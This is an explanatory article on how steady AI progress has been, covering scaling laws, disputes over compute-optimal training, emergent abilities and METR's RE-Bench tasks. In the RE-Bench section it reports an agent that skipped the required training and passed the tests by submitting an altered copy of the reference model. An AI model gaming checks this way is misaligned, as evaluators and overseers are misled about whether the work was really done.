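# How steady has AI progress been? Training scaling laws, RE-Bench and the length of tasks AI can do

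## What a straight line on a logarithmic scale means

Several measures of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) fall close to a straight line when researchers draw them on a logarithmic scale. One is the error of a language model, plotted against the amount of computation used to train it. Another is the length of the software tasks that AI can finish, plotted against each model's release date. The second graph comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which tests what AI models can do. Forecasters and AI companies extend lines like these to estimate what future models will be able to do, and those estimates depend on how steady the lines are.

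A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at the time of its release. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, which is called pre-training, and then train it further in post-training. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning in post-training. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. An AI agent is a model together with a scaffold, the software that lets it run commands, see the results and continue. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

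### Logarithmic axes

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, rather than equal amounts as on an ordinary axis. The step from 1 minute to 2 minutes is therefore as tall as the step from 4 hours to 8 hours.

Task lengths need a logarithmic scale because their range is so wide. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper behind the task-length graph, puts GPT-2 (2019) at 2 seconds and o3 (2025) at 110 minutes. On an ordinary axis 20 centimetres tall, with o3 at the top, GPT-2 would sit 0.06 millimetres above zero. On a logarithmic axis, each doubling takes up the same height, and the two models are a little under twelve doublings apart.

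A logarithmic scale makes large errors look small. A point that is off by a factor of two sits only about a twelfth of that graph's height from the line.

### Power laws and exponentials

People often run together two kinds of straight line that mean different things.

A power law is straight when both axes are logarithmic. The usual AI example is loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better), against training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training the model. In its simplest form the relation is

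L = k · C^(−α), or equivalently log L = log k − α · log C,

where L is loss, C is compute, and k and α are constants fitted to the data. Researchers call such fitted formulas scaling laws; some use model size or the amount of data in place of compute, and the full versions have extra terms. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. With α at 0.05, a value picked here only for illustration, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving it takes 2^20 times the compute, roughly a million.

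That formula relates the inputs to training to the results. It doesn't include a date, so it would hold just as well if nobody trained another model for ten years.

An exponential is a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis is linear, usually showing calendar time. METR's task-length graph is drawn this way, with the time horizon on the vertical axis. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model has a given predicted chance of success, usually 50%.

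A power law becomes an exponential trend over time when its input doubles at regular intervals. Kwa and colleagues cite estimates that the compute for training frontier models doubles every 6 to 10 months. At that rate, loss under the illustrative power law falls exponentially with time, halving every 10 to 17 years. If the spending stopped, loss would stop falling over time, even though its relationship to compute would be unchanged. A forecaster who extends the trend to future dates is therefore also assuming that its inputs will keep growing.

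### Doubling times

The equation for an exponential trend in time horizon is

log₂ H(t) = a + t/d,

where H(t) is the time horizon at date t, a is its logarithm at the starting date, and d is the doubling time. Each time t grows by d, the right-hand side grows by one, and H doubles. A short doubling time makes a steep line. To turn a doubling time into growth per year, raise 2 to the number of doublings that fit in a year: 2^(12/d) if d is in months, 2^(365/d) if it is in days.

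| Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 3.3 times | 23 months |
| 131 days | about 7 times | 14 months |
| 3.6 months | about 10 times | 12 months |
| 89 days | about 17 times | 10 months |

A difference of a few months in doubling time makes a large difference to yearly growth. Shortening the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6, a cut of slightly less than half, triples the yearly growth factor. Over two years, the faster trend grows by a factor of about 100 and the slower one by about 11.

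Forecasts depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. Kwa and colleagues estimate when models will reach a time horizon of 167 hours, a month of human working time, starting from o1's 39 minutes. That is about eight doublings, which take 4.8 years at 218 days each. If the 39 minutes was twice too high, the date slips by one doubling, or 0.6 years, but if the true doubling time was twice as long, it slips by another 4.8 years. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount moves the line up or down without changing its slope. Even a tenfold error of this kind shifts the dates on a 7-month trend by less than two years. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust their slope more than their figure for any one model, because a task set that is too easy or too hard skews every model's horizon in much the same direction.

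### Other curves on the same axes

Linear growth, a fixed amount gained each year, appears as a flattening curve on a logarithmic axis. If the time horizon grew by 10 minutes a year, it would take one year to go from 10 minutes to 20, two years to go from 20 to 40, and four years to go from 40 to 80. Each doubling would take twice as long as the last, even though the yearly gain stayed the same.

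Superexponential growth bends upward because the doubling time keeps shrinking. If it shrinks fast enough, the quantity reaches infinity at a definite date. For example, if the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months. If the doubling times shrink more slowly, roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum is infinite and the quantity stays finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls any curve that reaches infinity in finite time "singular growth", and places doubly exponential growth (in which the logarithm itself grows exponentially) between that and ordinary exponential growth.

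The same paper discusses a reason to find straight lines surprising. If a quantity A feeds its own growth, increasing at a rate of k·A^r, its slope on a logarithmic axis is that rate divided by A, or k·A^(r−1). The slope falls as A grows if r is below 1 and rises if r is above 1, so the line stays straight only if r is exactly 1. Economists call this a "knife-edge" case, and it seems extremely unlikely to occur in nature. The paper replies that this argument depends mostly on the assumed formula, which seems right. Exponential growth may also come from outside the feedback loop, for example from budgets that grow by a similar percentage each year, and then it doesn't require r to be exactly 1.

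A logistic curve, or S-curve, is hard to tell from an exponential at first because it starts out growing exponentially, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Its percentage growth rate is the starting rate multiplied by the fraction of the ceiling remaining. At 1% of the ceiling, growth runs at 99% of the starting rate, and at 10% of the ceiling, at 90%. Halfway up is the inflection point, where the curve on an ordinary axis stops steepening. By then the growth rate has halved, but the curve is only one doubling below the original exponential. METR's estimates for single models are hardly more precise than that. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a re-estimate on an enlarged task set, puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729, about one doubling either way. So a logistic trend could be halfway to its ceiling before the newest point on the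 graph revealed the slowdown.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's time horizon estimates for 15 frontier models and puts the inflection point at 6 June 2025, already in the past. The paper does not claim to have shown a plateau, only that the data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or a logistic curve. Kwa and colleagues had already conceded that the early part of a logistic curve looks very like an exponential, and that nobody can predict a plateau before the data show some levelling. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the time horizon itself, whereas METR minimises errors in its logarithm. With their method, a miss of 20 minutes on a recent model outweighs any possible miss on GPT-2, so the latest few models largely determine the shape of the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it unfair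 to compare the two fits by their errors.

### Three tests of steadiness

Calling a trend steady can mean that its points lie near the line, that its slope has stayed the same, or that the line correctly predicted points that weren't used to fit it. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

Scatter is the easiest to check. The usual statistic is R², the share of the variation in the plotted values that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 means that every point is exactly on the line. Kwa and colleagues report an R² of at least 0.96 for their exponential. That is high, and it is enough to reject some alternatives, such as a linear trend, which they found fits the same data poorly.

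A high R² does not show that the slope has held constant. For example, if a quantity starts at 1 and doubles once a year for six years, then twice a year for two, its yearly base-2 logarithms are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10. The best single straight line through those nine points has an R² of 0.98, even though the pace of growth doubled after the sixth year. The line's slope is 1.18 doublings a year, which matches neither period. If the new pace continues for two more years, the extended line will be too low by a factor of nearly six. R² is high because the quantity has risen a thousandfold, and almost any rising line accounts for most of a rise that big.

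Forecasters call the date when the slope changes a trend break, and METR's graph may contain one. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 196 days for a line starting in 2019, 131 days for one starting in 2023, and 89 days for one starting in 2024. The later windows hold fewer models, and anyone who picks a starting date after seeing the graph can usually find a steeper stretch. Still, the slope since 2024 is more than twice as steep as the slope since 2019, even though the longer line fits well, so a high R² doesn't rule out a trend break.

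A more flexible curve would fit the bend, but a double exponential can match a plain exponential arbitrarily closely, so it always fits past data at least as well, whether or not it is true. With only 12 frontier models, Kwa and colleagues judged that extra parameters would more likely fit noise than improve the forecast.

One can choose between curves by testing how well each predicts data it was not fitted to. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, tests eight curves this way, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of the data, measured how far it missed later points, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It compared the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after the cut-off. A curve that fits noise in the early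 data does badly on this test. On three of the four measures of AI capability examined, curves that allowed for a speed-up predicted better than a single straight line, though several of them did about equally well and the data could not determine one growth rate.

Even this is easier than a real forecast, because whoever chose the eight candidates had already seen what happened. Predictions recorded before the results came in are better evidence. The logistic curve of Ge and colleagues is a small example. A logistic's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, and the leading models around June 2025 stood near 100 minutes on METR's original tasks, so the fit implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among their 15 models, reached 289 minutes on the same tasks. The interval on that estimate extends down to 110 minutes, so this one model does not refute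 the curve. But the next results did not support it either. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

### The "straight lines on graphs" view

Some people who work with these graphs now expect the straight lines to continue by default. Joel Becker, a co-author of METR's task-length paper, writes in *Straight lines on graphs*, a post on the blog joelbkr, that AI progress is fast and also "remarkably regular over time". Becker says hardly anyone comes to this view through argument. People start out suspicious, make their own predictions, and eventually notice that the lines were more accurate. In a talk summarised by the conference organiser AI Engineer, Becker also treats such lines as useful defaults because they have lasted. An audience member raised the exception of a new design that improves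 capabilities without a matching increase in compute.

AI is far better at some kinds of work than at others. Becker's starting assumption is that its abilities are at very different levels but improve at similar rates, doubling every 3 to 7 months. On a logarithmic graph, they would form a set of parallel lines. Becker does not believe this is literally true.

The view rests on a claim about prediction, the most demanding of the three tests, and the post supports that claim with experience, not a scored record. Becker acknowledges this in a footnote that describes the post as mostly illustrative and not as providing much direct evidence. Most of the guesses that turned out less accurate than the straight lines were private, so nobody can go back and count them. There is also a selection problem, because people share graphs less often when the trend isn't straight. A reader raised this problem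 under the post, perhaps by accident, by quoting Gordon Moore, whose "law" about computer chips is a famous example of a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Moore observed that the name had come to cover almost anything in the semiconductor industry that looks straight on such a scale.

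## Training loss against compute

The oldest of these lines plots training loss against compute. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after "I really like", do the same for every other token in the test text, and average the results. This average is the loss, which they also call the cross-entropy or the log-perplexity.

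A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. At 10%, the loss would be 2.30. Small differences in loss can matter. A fall from 2.0 to 1.9 means the typical probability given to the right token rises from 13.5% to 15%.

### Power laws in size, data and compute

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many Transformers, the network design behind most language models. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power of model size, dataset size or training compute when the other two were not limiting it.

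| Input | Exponent | Range, in factors of ten | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.076 | six | loss 16% lower |
| Data | 0.095 | just over two | loss 20% lower |
| Compute | 0.050 | eight | loss 11% lower |

The compute row assumes that the developer picks the best model size for each compute budget. Across all eight factors of ten, an exponent of 0.050 reduces the loss to about 40% of its starting value. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by a smaller absolute amount than the one before. Starting from a loss of 3.0, three successive tenfold increases lower it by 0.33, 0.29 and 0.26.

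Design details had little effect on loss. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a much narrower one with 48 layers. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the power laws at the upper end of the range they tested, though they noted that the curves must eventually flatten because loss cannot reach zero.

### The floor under the loss

Loss cannot reach zero because text is not fully predictable. After the words "my sister's name is", even a perfect predictor could only spread its probability over many names. Researchers call what remains the irreducible loss, and the simple power laws above have no term for it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added one:

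L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. The team at Google's DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

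For a model with 1 billion parameters (N) and 20 billion training tokens (D), N^0.34 is 1,148, so the size term is 406.4/1,148, or 0.35. D^0.28 is 766, so the data term is 410.7/766, or 0.54. Adding these to the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of 2.58. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or 1.2 × 10^20 operations for this model. Each further row of the table multiplies both size and data by ten, and therefore compute by a hundred.

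| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (operations) | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.58 | 0.89 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.13 | 0.44 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.91 | 0.22 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.80 | 0.11 |

The last column halves from row to row and forms an almost straight line on two logarithmic axes. The size and data terms shrink at slightly different rates, but the resulting curve is too slight to see. The predicted loss itself falls by 17%, then 10%, then 6%, so its line flattens. Fitting a power law without a floor to neighbouring rows would give an exponent of 0.041 at the top of the table and 0.013 at the bottom.

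Total loss therefore flattens even when the scaling law holds perfectly. The formula doesn't account for all the curvature, though. Hoffmann and colleagues got different slopes when they fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs. They left that curvature out of their projections.

### Two good fits that disagreed

Weng's review of the field, *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026), describes the core use of a scaling law as deciding how to divide scarce compute between model size and data. The two papers differ greatly on how to do this. Kaplan's team found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, so ten times the compute should go into a model about 5.4 times bigger, with only 1.9 times the data. Hoffmann's team put the exponent near 0.5, so size and data should each grow about 3.2 times. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the model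 would be 155 times bigger under Kaplan's rule and 32 times bigger under Hoffmann's.

DeepMind tested the second rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

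Hoffmann's team blamed the disagreement on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so the learning rate was still high at the point where a short run would have finished, and this made small amounts of data look less useful than they are. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced the old result and then changed the set-up step by step. These are their figures for one of two datasets:

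| Set-up | Exponent for the best model size | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's method | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Also lowering the learning rate on schedule | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 0.997 |

(The original team's raw exponent was 0.88, which they corrected to 0.73.) Most of the gap came from choices that distorted the results for small models more than for large ones. The original team left out the compute used by the network's last layer, which is about 10% of the total in the experiment's larger models and about 90% in the smallest. Their warm-up, a period in which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than some small models should have trained in total. They also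 used the same batch size (the amount of text processed between adjustments to the model) for all models, which gave the small ones too few adjustments. The learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann suspected was the cause, moved the exponent by only 0.03.

A trend can fit a straight line closely and still have the wrong slope. The reproduction of the old method had the highest R² in the table but the least accurate exponent. Its errors grew smoothly as the models got smaller, so the points stayed close to a line while its slope changed. Porian and colleagues also found that their fixes cut the loss a lot at small scales but only marginally at large ones. Badly tuned small runs therefore make scaling up appear to reduce loss more than it does.

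Hoffmann's constants also contained a mistake. The team had estimated the best split between parameters and training tokens in three ways. Two gave about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, but the fitted formula implied about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from the positions and colours of the dots in one of Hoffmann's graphs, then refitted the formula to 240 runs. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. These values imply about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods.

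Hoffmann's team reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that this precision would require about 600,000 training runs, and the team had fewer than 500. The range was too narrow because the fitting program stopped too early, as members of the original team confirmed. Rounding added to the problem, since cutting β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

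With the refitted constants, the predicted losses for the four models in the table are 2.53, 2.13, 1.96 and 1.88. The two fits almost agree on the 10-billion-parameter model, which lies within the range of the original data, but differ by 0.08 on the trillion-parameter model. Most of that difference comes from their estimates of the loss floor, which no run in the data came close to. The hundreds of experiments were enough to describe the loss of models like those tested, but they left much more doubt about how far loss could still fall.

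### Predicting large runs from small ones

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the most demanding public test of a scaling law. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted its final loss without using any partial results from the run. It fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss, C is compute and c is the lowest loss the curve approaches, to models it had trained by the same method with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data, and GPT-4's final loss fell on the fitted curve.

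A prediction for ten thousand times more compute has to include the floor. A straight line through the top two rows of the table of predicted losses would give a loss of 1.46 there, which is below the floor of 1.69, so no model could reach it.

This is still only one success. OpenAI made the prediction itself and published the result afterwards, as a graph without a stated error. Companies have little reason to publish predictions that fail. OpenAI also used the same method for the small runs and the large one, so the result doesn't show what happens when developers change their methods.

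Later tests cover more runs but extrapolate less far. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) takes 245 of Hoffmann's runs, fits formulas to the 221 with up to 4 billion parameters, and predicts the loss of the larger ones. A power law missed by 1.34% on average, and a formula that allows for curvature missed by 0.79%. Both figures leave out poorly trained models with a loss above 3.15. Between the second and third rows of the table, a hundred times the compute lowers the loss by only 10%, so a 1.34% error in the loss is equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of about 1.75.

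The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a scaling law for models of particle-physics data that predicted five later runs to within 1%. The largest run used 113 times as much compute as any run in the fit. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds scaling laws even among models of a few million parameters, given rigorous tuning, but advises care in extending them. An earlier survey had found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models.

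### Did pre-training stop paying off?

In late 2024, press reports suggested that scaling was becoming less effective. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarized the claim that the leading companies' next models had not improved as expected, despite bigger networks, more data and more processing power. It cited anonymous OpenAI staff, who had told reporters that a model code-named Orion, a quarter of the way through its training, was about as good as GPT-4. OpenAI later released Orion as GPT-4.5.

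None of that measured loss. A scaling law can hold exactly while customers and investors find the results disappointing, because each further gain costs ten or a hundred times as much as the last. Companies can also spend less on pre-training because other investments bring better returns.

The second explanation has good support. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies putting their compute into reasoning models instead, which for a time gave comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. It quotes Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, saying that pre-training was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". With log-linear returns, each tenfold increase in spending buys about the same improvement. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single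 base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of progress from post-training alone. Over the same period Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains from scaling up pre-training. SemiAnalysis also says that OpenAI had pre-training problems, which it later fixed, and if that is right, the trouble was at least partly specific to OpenAI.

The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, compared GPT-4.5 with a trend estimated from Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so differences in method between them should be small. The post uses them to estimate how benchmark scores rise with compute, and therefore how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times its compute should be. GPT-4.5 was on or above the trend. This is weaker evidence of steady returns to compute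 than it looks, because OpenAI had about two years between the two models to improve its data and methods, and those improvements could have hidden a fall in the returns.

Direct evidence came in November 2026, when OpenAI published a graph of the pre-training loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, again measured on its own code. Raschka took the graph as confirmation that pre-training was not levelling off. In a METR post, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to it. On these lines, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

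The graph rules out a plateau at OpenAI, but it can't show whether the scaling law held, because its horizontal axis is release date rather than training compute. Raschka says he would love to see the same plot against compute. If OpenAI reused one base model for much of 2024 and 2025, the graph should be nearly flat and then steep even if the relation between loss and compute never changed.

The test data are also a problem. More code in the training mix would lower the loss on code without making the model better at everything, and Raschka mentions the share of code as one of the things developers still adjust. OpenAI's graph compares models by their loss on one fixed dataset. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided that kind of comparison because their models had learned from different data, and used benchmark scores instead.

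In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-leader of the 2020 study, released the company's loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. This is an informed account that the method still works inside a leading company, but outsiders cannot verify it from a curve of loss over time.

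Recent figures for loss against compute are available only from smaller developers. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, gives losses for four runs at budgets roughly ten times apart, from 10^21 to 10^24 operations. On private code, loss in bits per byte (a unit that allows for differences in tokenization) fell from 0.246 to 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194, or by 10%, 9% and 4%. The last step was also the smallest in percentage terms on research papers and on mathematics. Steps normally shrink when loss has a floor, but the last one shrank more than a fixed floor would explain if the runs were exactly ten times apart. One imperfectly tuned run could be the cause, but four points are too few to tell.

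Magic also reports matching a leading open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with about 50 times less compute. A better training method can evidently move the whole line a long way, so any set of fitted constants describes only one method.

### Sudden abilities

Models have often seemed to gain abilities abruptly while their loss fell smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 10^23.

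Test scores that stayed flat as models grew have misled experts. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the cause was the network's design or its training objective. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, later beat chance without the changes they had suggested.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attribute the jumps to how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is 30 tokens long and the grader gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the rest, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^30. The loss per token is −ln p, so p^30 equals e^(−30 × loss). In the table, the loss halves from each row to the next.

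| Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all 30 are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% | 0.0006% | 9.9 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 0.25% | 5.4 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 5% | 2.9 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 22% | 1.5 |
| 0.025 | 98% | 47% | 0.7 |

On a test of 100 questions, the top two models would most likely both score zero, so the results would show no progress between them. The bottom model would get almost half the answers right. Yet the number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the top model to the bottom one.

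Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on real outputs from four sizes of GPT-3. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers in arithmetic problems, the jumps turned into smooth curves. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on whole answers. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities listed for BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules: an exact match with the right answer, and a multiple-choice mark for picking the right option. That is weaker evidence if most of the tests used those rules anyway. More convincingly, LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when they graded the probabilities it gave to the options.

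The reply explains the shape of the curves well, but the jumps are just as real to someone who needs a whole program to run, because 29 correct tokens out of 30 may be worthless to them. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. They had measured loss on six of their emergent tasks and found that it improved among small models whose scores were flat. They objected that this didn't show at what scale the scores would start to rise sharply.

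In principle, one can answer that with the table's formula by measuring how the loss on correct answers falls among small models, extending the curve, and converting it into a score. The conversion assumes that each token is right or wrong independently of the others. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that this is false, though their curves still resembled the published ones. The assumption is presumably less accurate for models that can notice and correct a mistake.

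### From loss to test scores

OpenAI had some success with a similar approach. Besides GPT-4's loss, it predicted the model's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with up to 1,000 times less compute. It used the average logarithm of the pass rate, which keeps changing while the rate is still close to zero. It excluded the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training ended. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. OpenAI said some abilities remained hard to predict. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, for example, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

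Test scores in general have been hard to predict from loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study that had related scores to loss. Under the usual method, scores should follow a straight line once the loss is transformed with a simple function. They did so on 18 of the 46 tests, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as the models improved, went up and down, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

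Seemingly harmless details, such as which text was used to measure loss, changed how two training datasets compared. On a test of everyday reasoning, the datasets produced identical trends when loss was measured on one collection of text, but one looked much better when loss was measured on computer code. On a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch reversed which dataset came out ahead.

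The 39% success rate is for one method on small research models, and it probably understates what is possible. A test counts as a failure if its scores follow an S-curve, even though that shape is regular. One trend that was invisible in one study was clear in another because the second study's models covered a wider range of losses.

Scores on multiple-choice tests, which many benchmarks use, are hard to predict as models scale up. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces this to the probability that models put on wrong options. Loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, but the mark also depends on the probability of each wrong option. If a model raises its probability for the right option from 20% to 30%, and its probability for one wrong option from 15% to 35%, its loss on the right answer improves but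 its mark goes from right to wrong.

Better forecasting methods make test accuracy easier to predict. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's accuracy on 66 tests from its accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens, rather than its average loss. The network's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves fitted to the loss. Both errors are small, but the network relies on accuracy measured earlier in training, which a forecaster doesn't have before training a model far larger than any that exists.

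Post-training makes pre-training loss an even weaker guide to the capabilities of frontier models. Kaplan points out that pre-training loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. If SemiAnalysis is right that GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5 share a base model, the whole advance from GPT-4o to GPT-5 came without any improvement in the base model's loss.

### Adding dates

Forecasting loss from a scaling law requires an assumption about how fast compute will grow. With Hoffmann's constants, the loss above the floor halves each time compute grows a hundredfold. Kwa and colleagues cite a doubling time of 6 to 10 months for frontier training compute, and at that rate each halving takes 3.3 to 5.5 years. A developer that found a method equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute would gain about two years' progress at once.

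Under the same law, loss can therefore fall steadily, stay flat or drop suddenly over time, depending on how the developer's budget and methods change.

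## RE-Bench: AI agents and human experts on research engineering tasks

Training loss doesn't show what work a model can do. RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) tests AI agents on some of the engineering work that goes into building AI models. METR released it in November 2024 to see how far agents could automate AI research, and gave the same tasks to human experts for comparison.

### Seven tasks with a running score

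The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with Neev Parikh of METR, goes through the seven tasks, which METR calls environments.

| Task | What the agent or expert has to improve |
|---|---|
| Optimise a kernel | Speed of a low-level program for a graphics chip (GPU) |
| Optimise LLM Foundry | Running time of a script that fine-tunes a language model |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Prediction of the best settings for a model too big to train |
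| Fix embedding | Loss of a model whose first layer someone has scrambled |
| Restricted architecture | Loss of a language model built without division or exponentiation |
| Fine-tune GPT-2 | How often a larger model prefers its answers to a baseline's |
| Rust scaffolding | GPT-3.5's results on programming-contest problems |

METR wanted tasks on which people could make some progress quickly but would not reach the maximum score in eight hours. It also avoided problems whose solutions are widely available online, which is why the tasks have odd restrictions. The Scaling Law Experiment is a small version of the forecasting problem that developers face before a big training run. The agent may train models with up to 10^16 operations, and must predict the best settings and the loss for a model trained with 5 × 10^16 operations.

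Optimise LLM Foundry is a good example of the scoring. The script copies a language model, converts its format and trains it a little further. The agent has to make the script faster without changing what it produces. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives the starting runtime as 300 seconds and the reference solution's as 94. The person who designed a task also wrote its reference solution, usually over several days. METR counts the starting solution as 0 and the reference as 1:

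score = (start − result) / (start − reference)

If the scale is linear in seconds, a script that takes 197 seconds scores 0.5. Scores can go above 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the script's runtime to 47 seconds, which the model card describes as double the human reference score. The script did run twice as fast as the human reference, but on a scale linear in seconds it would score 1.23, and even a script that took no time would score only 1.46. On a scale linear in the logarithm of the runtime, 47 seconds would score 1.60. So a gain of 0.1 can mean different things on different tasks, and the headline figure is an average over all of them. Parikh also agrees that the first gains on any task are much easier than the later ones.

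Tests check that the script still produces a trained model. Parikh recalls an agent that skipped the training and passed the tests by submitting an altered copy of the reference model.

The human scores come from 71 eight-hour runs by 61 people with professional machine-learning experience, according to METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025). METR recruited them from its professional networks, its job applicants and graduate programmes, and gave each a task in their own area. They could use the internet and AI assistants, so RE-Bench compares an agent working alone with an expert who has the AI tools of 2024. The experts' mean score after eight hours was 0.64. Parikh thinks the best engineers in the world would do substantially better, but METR couldn't recruit many of them.

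### Scores at different time budgets

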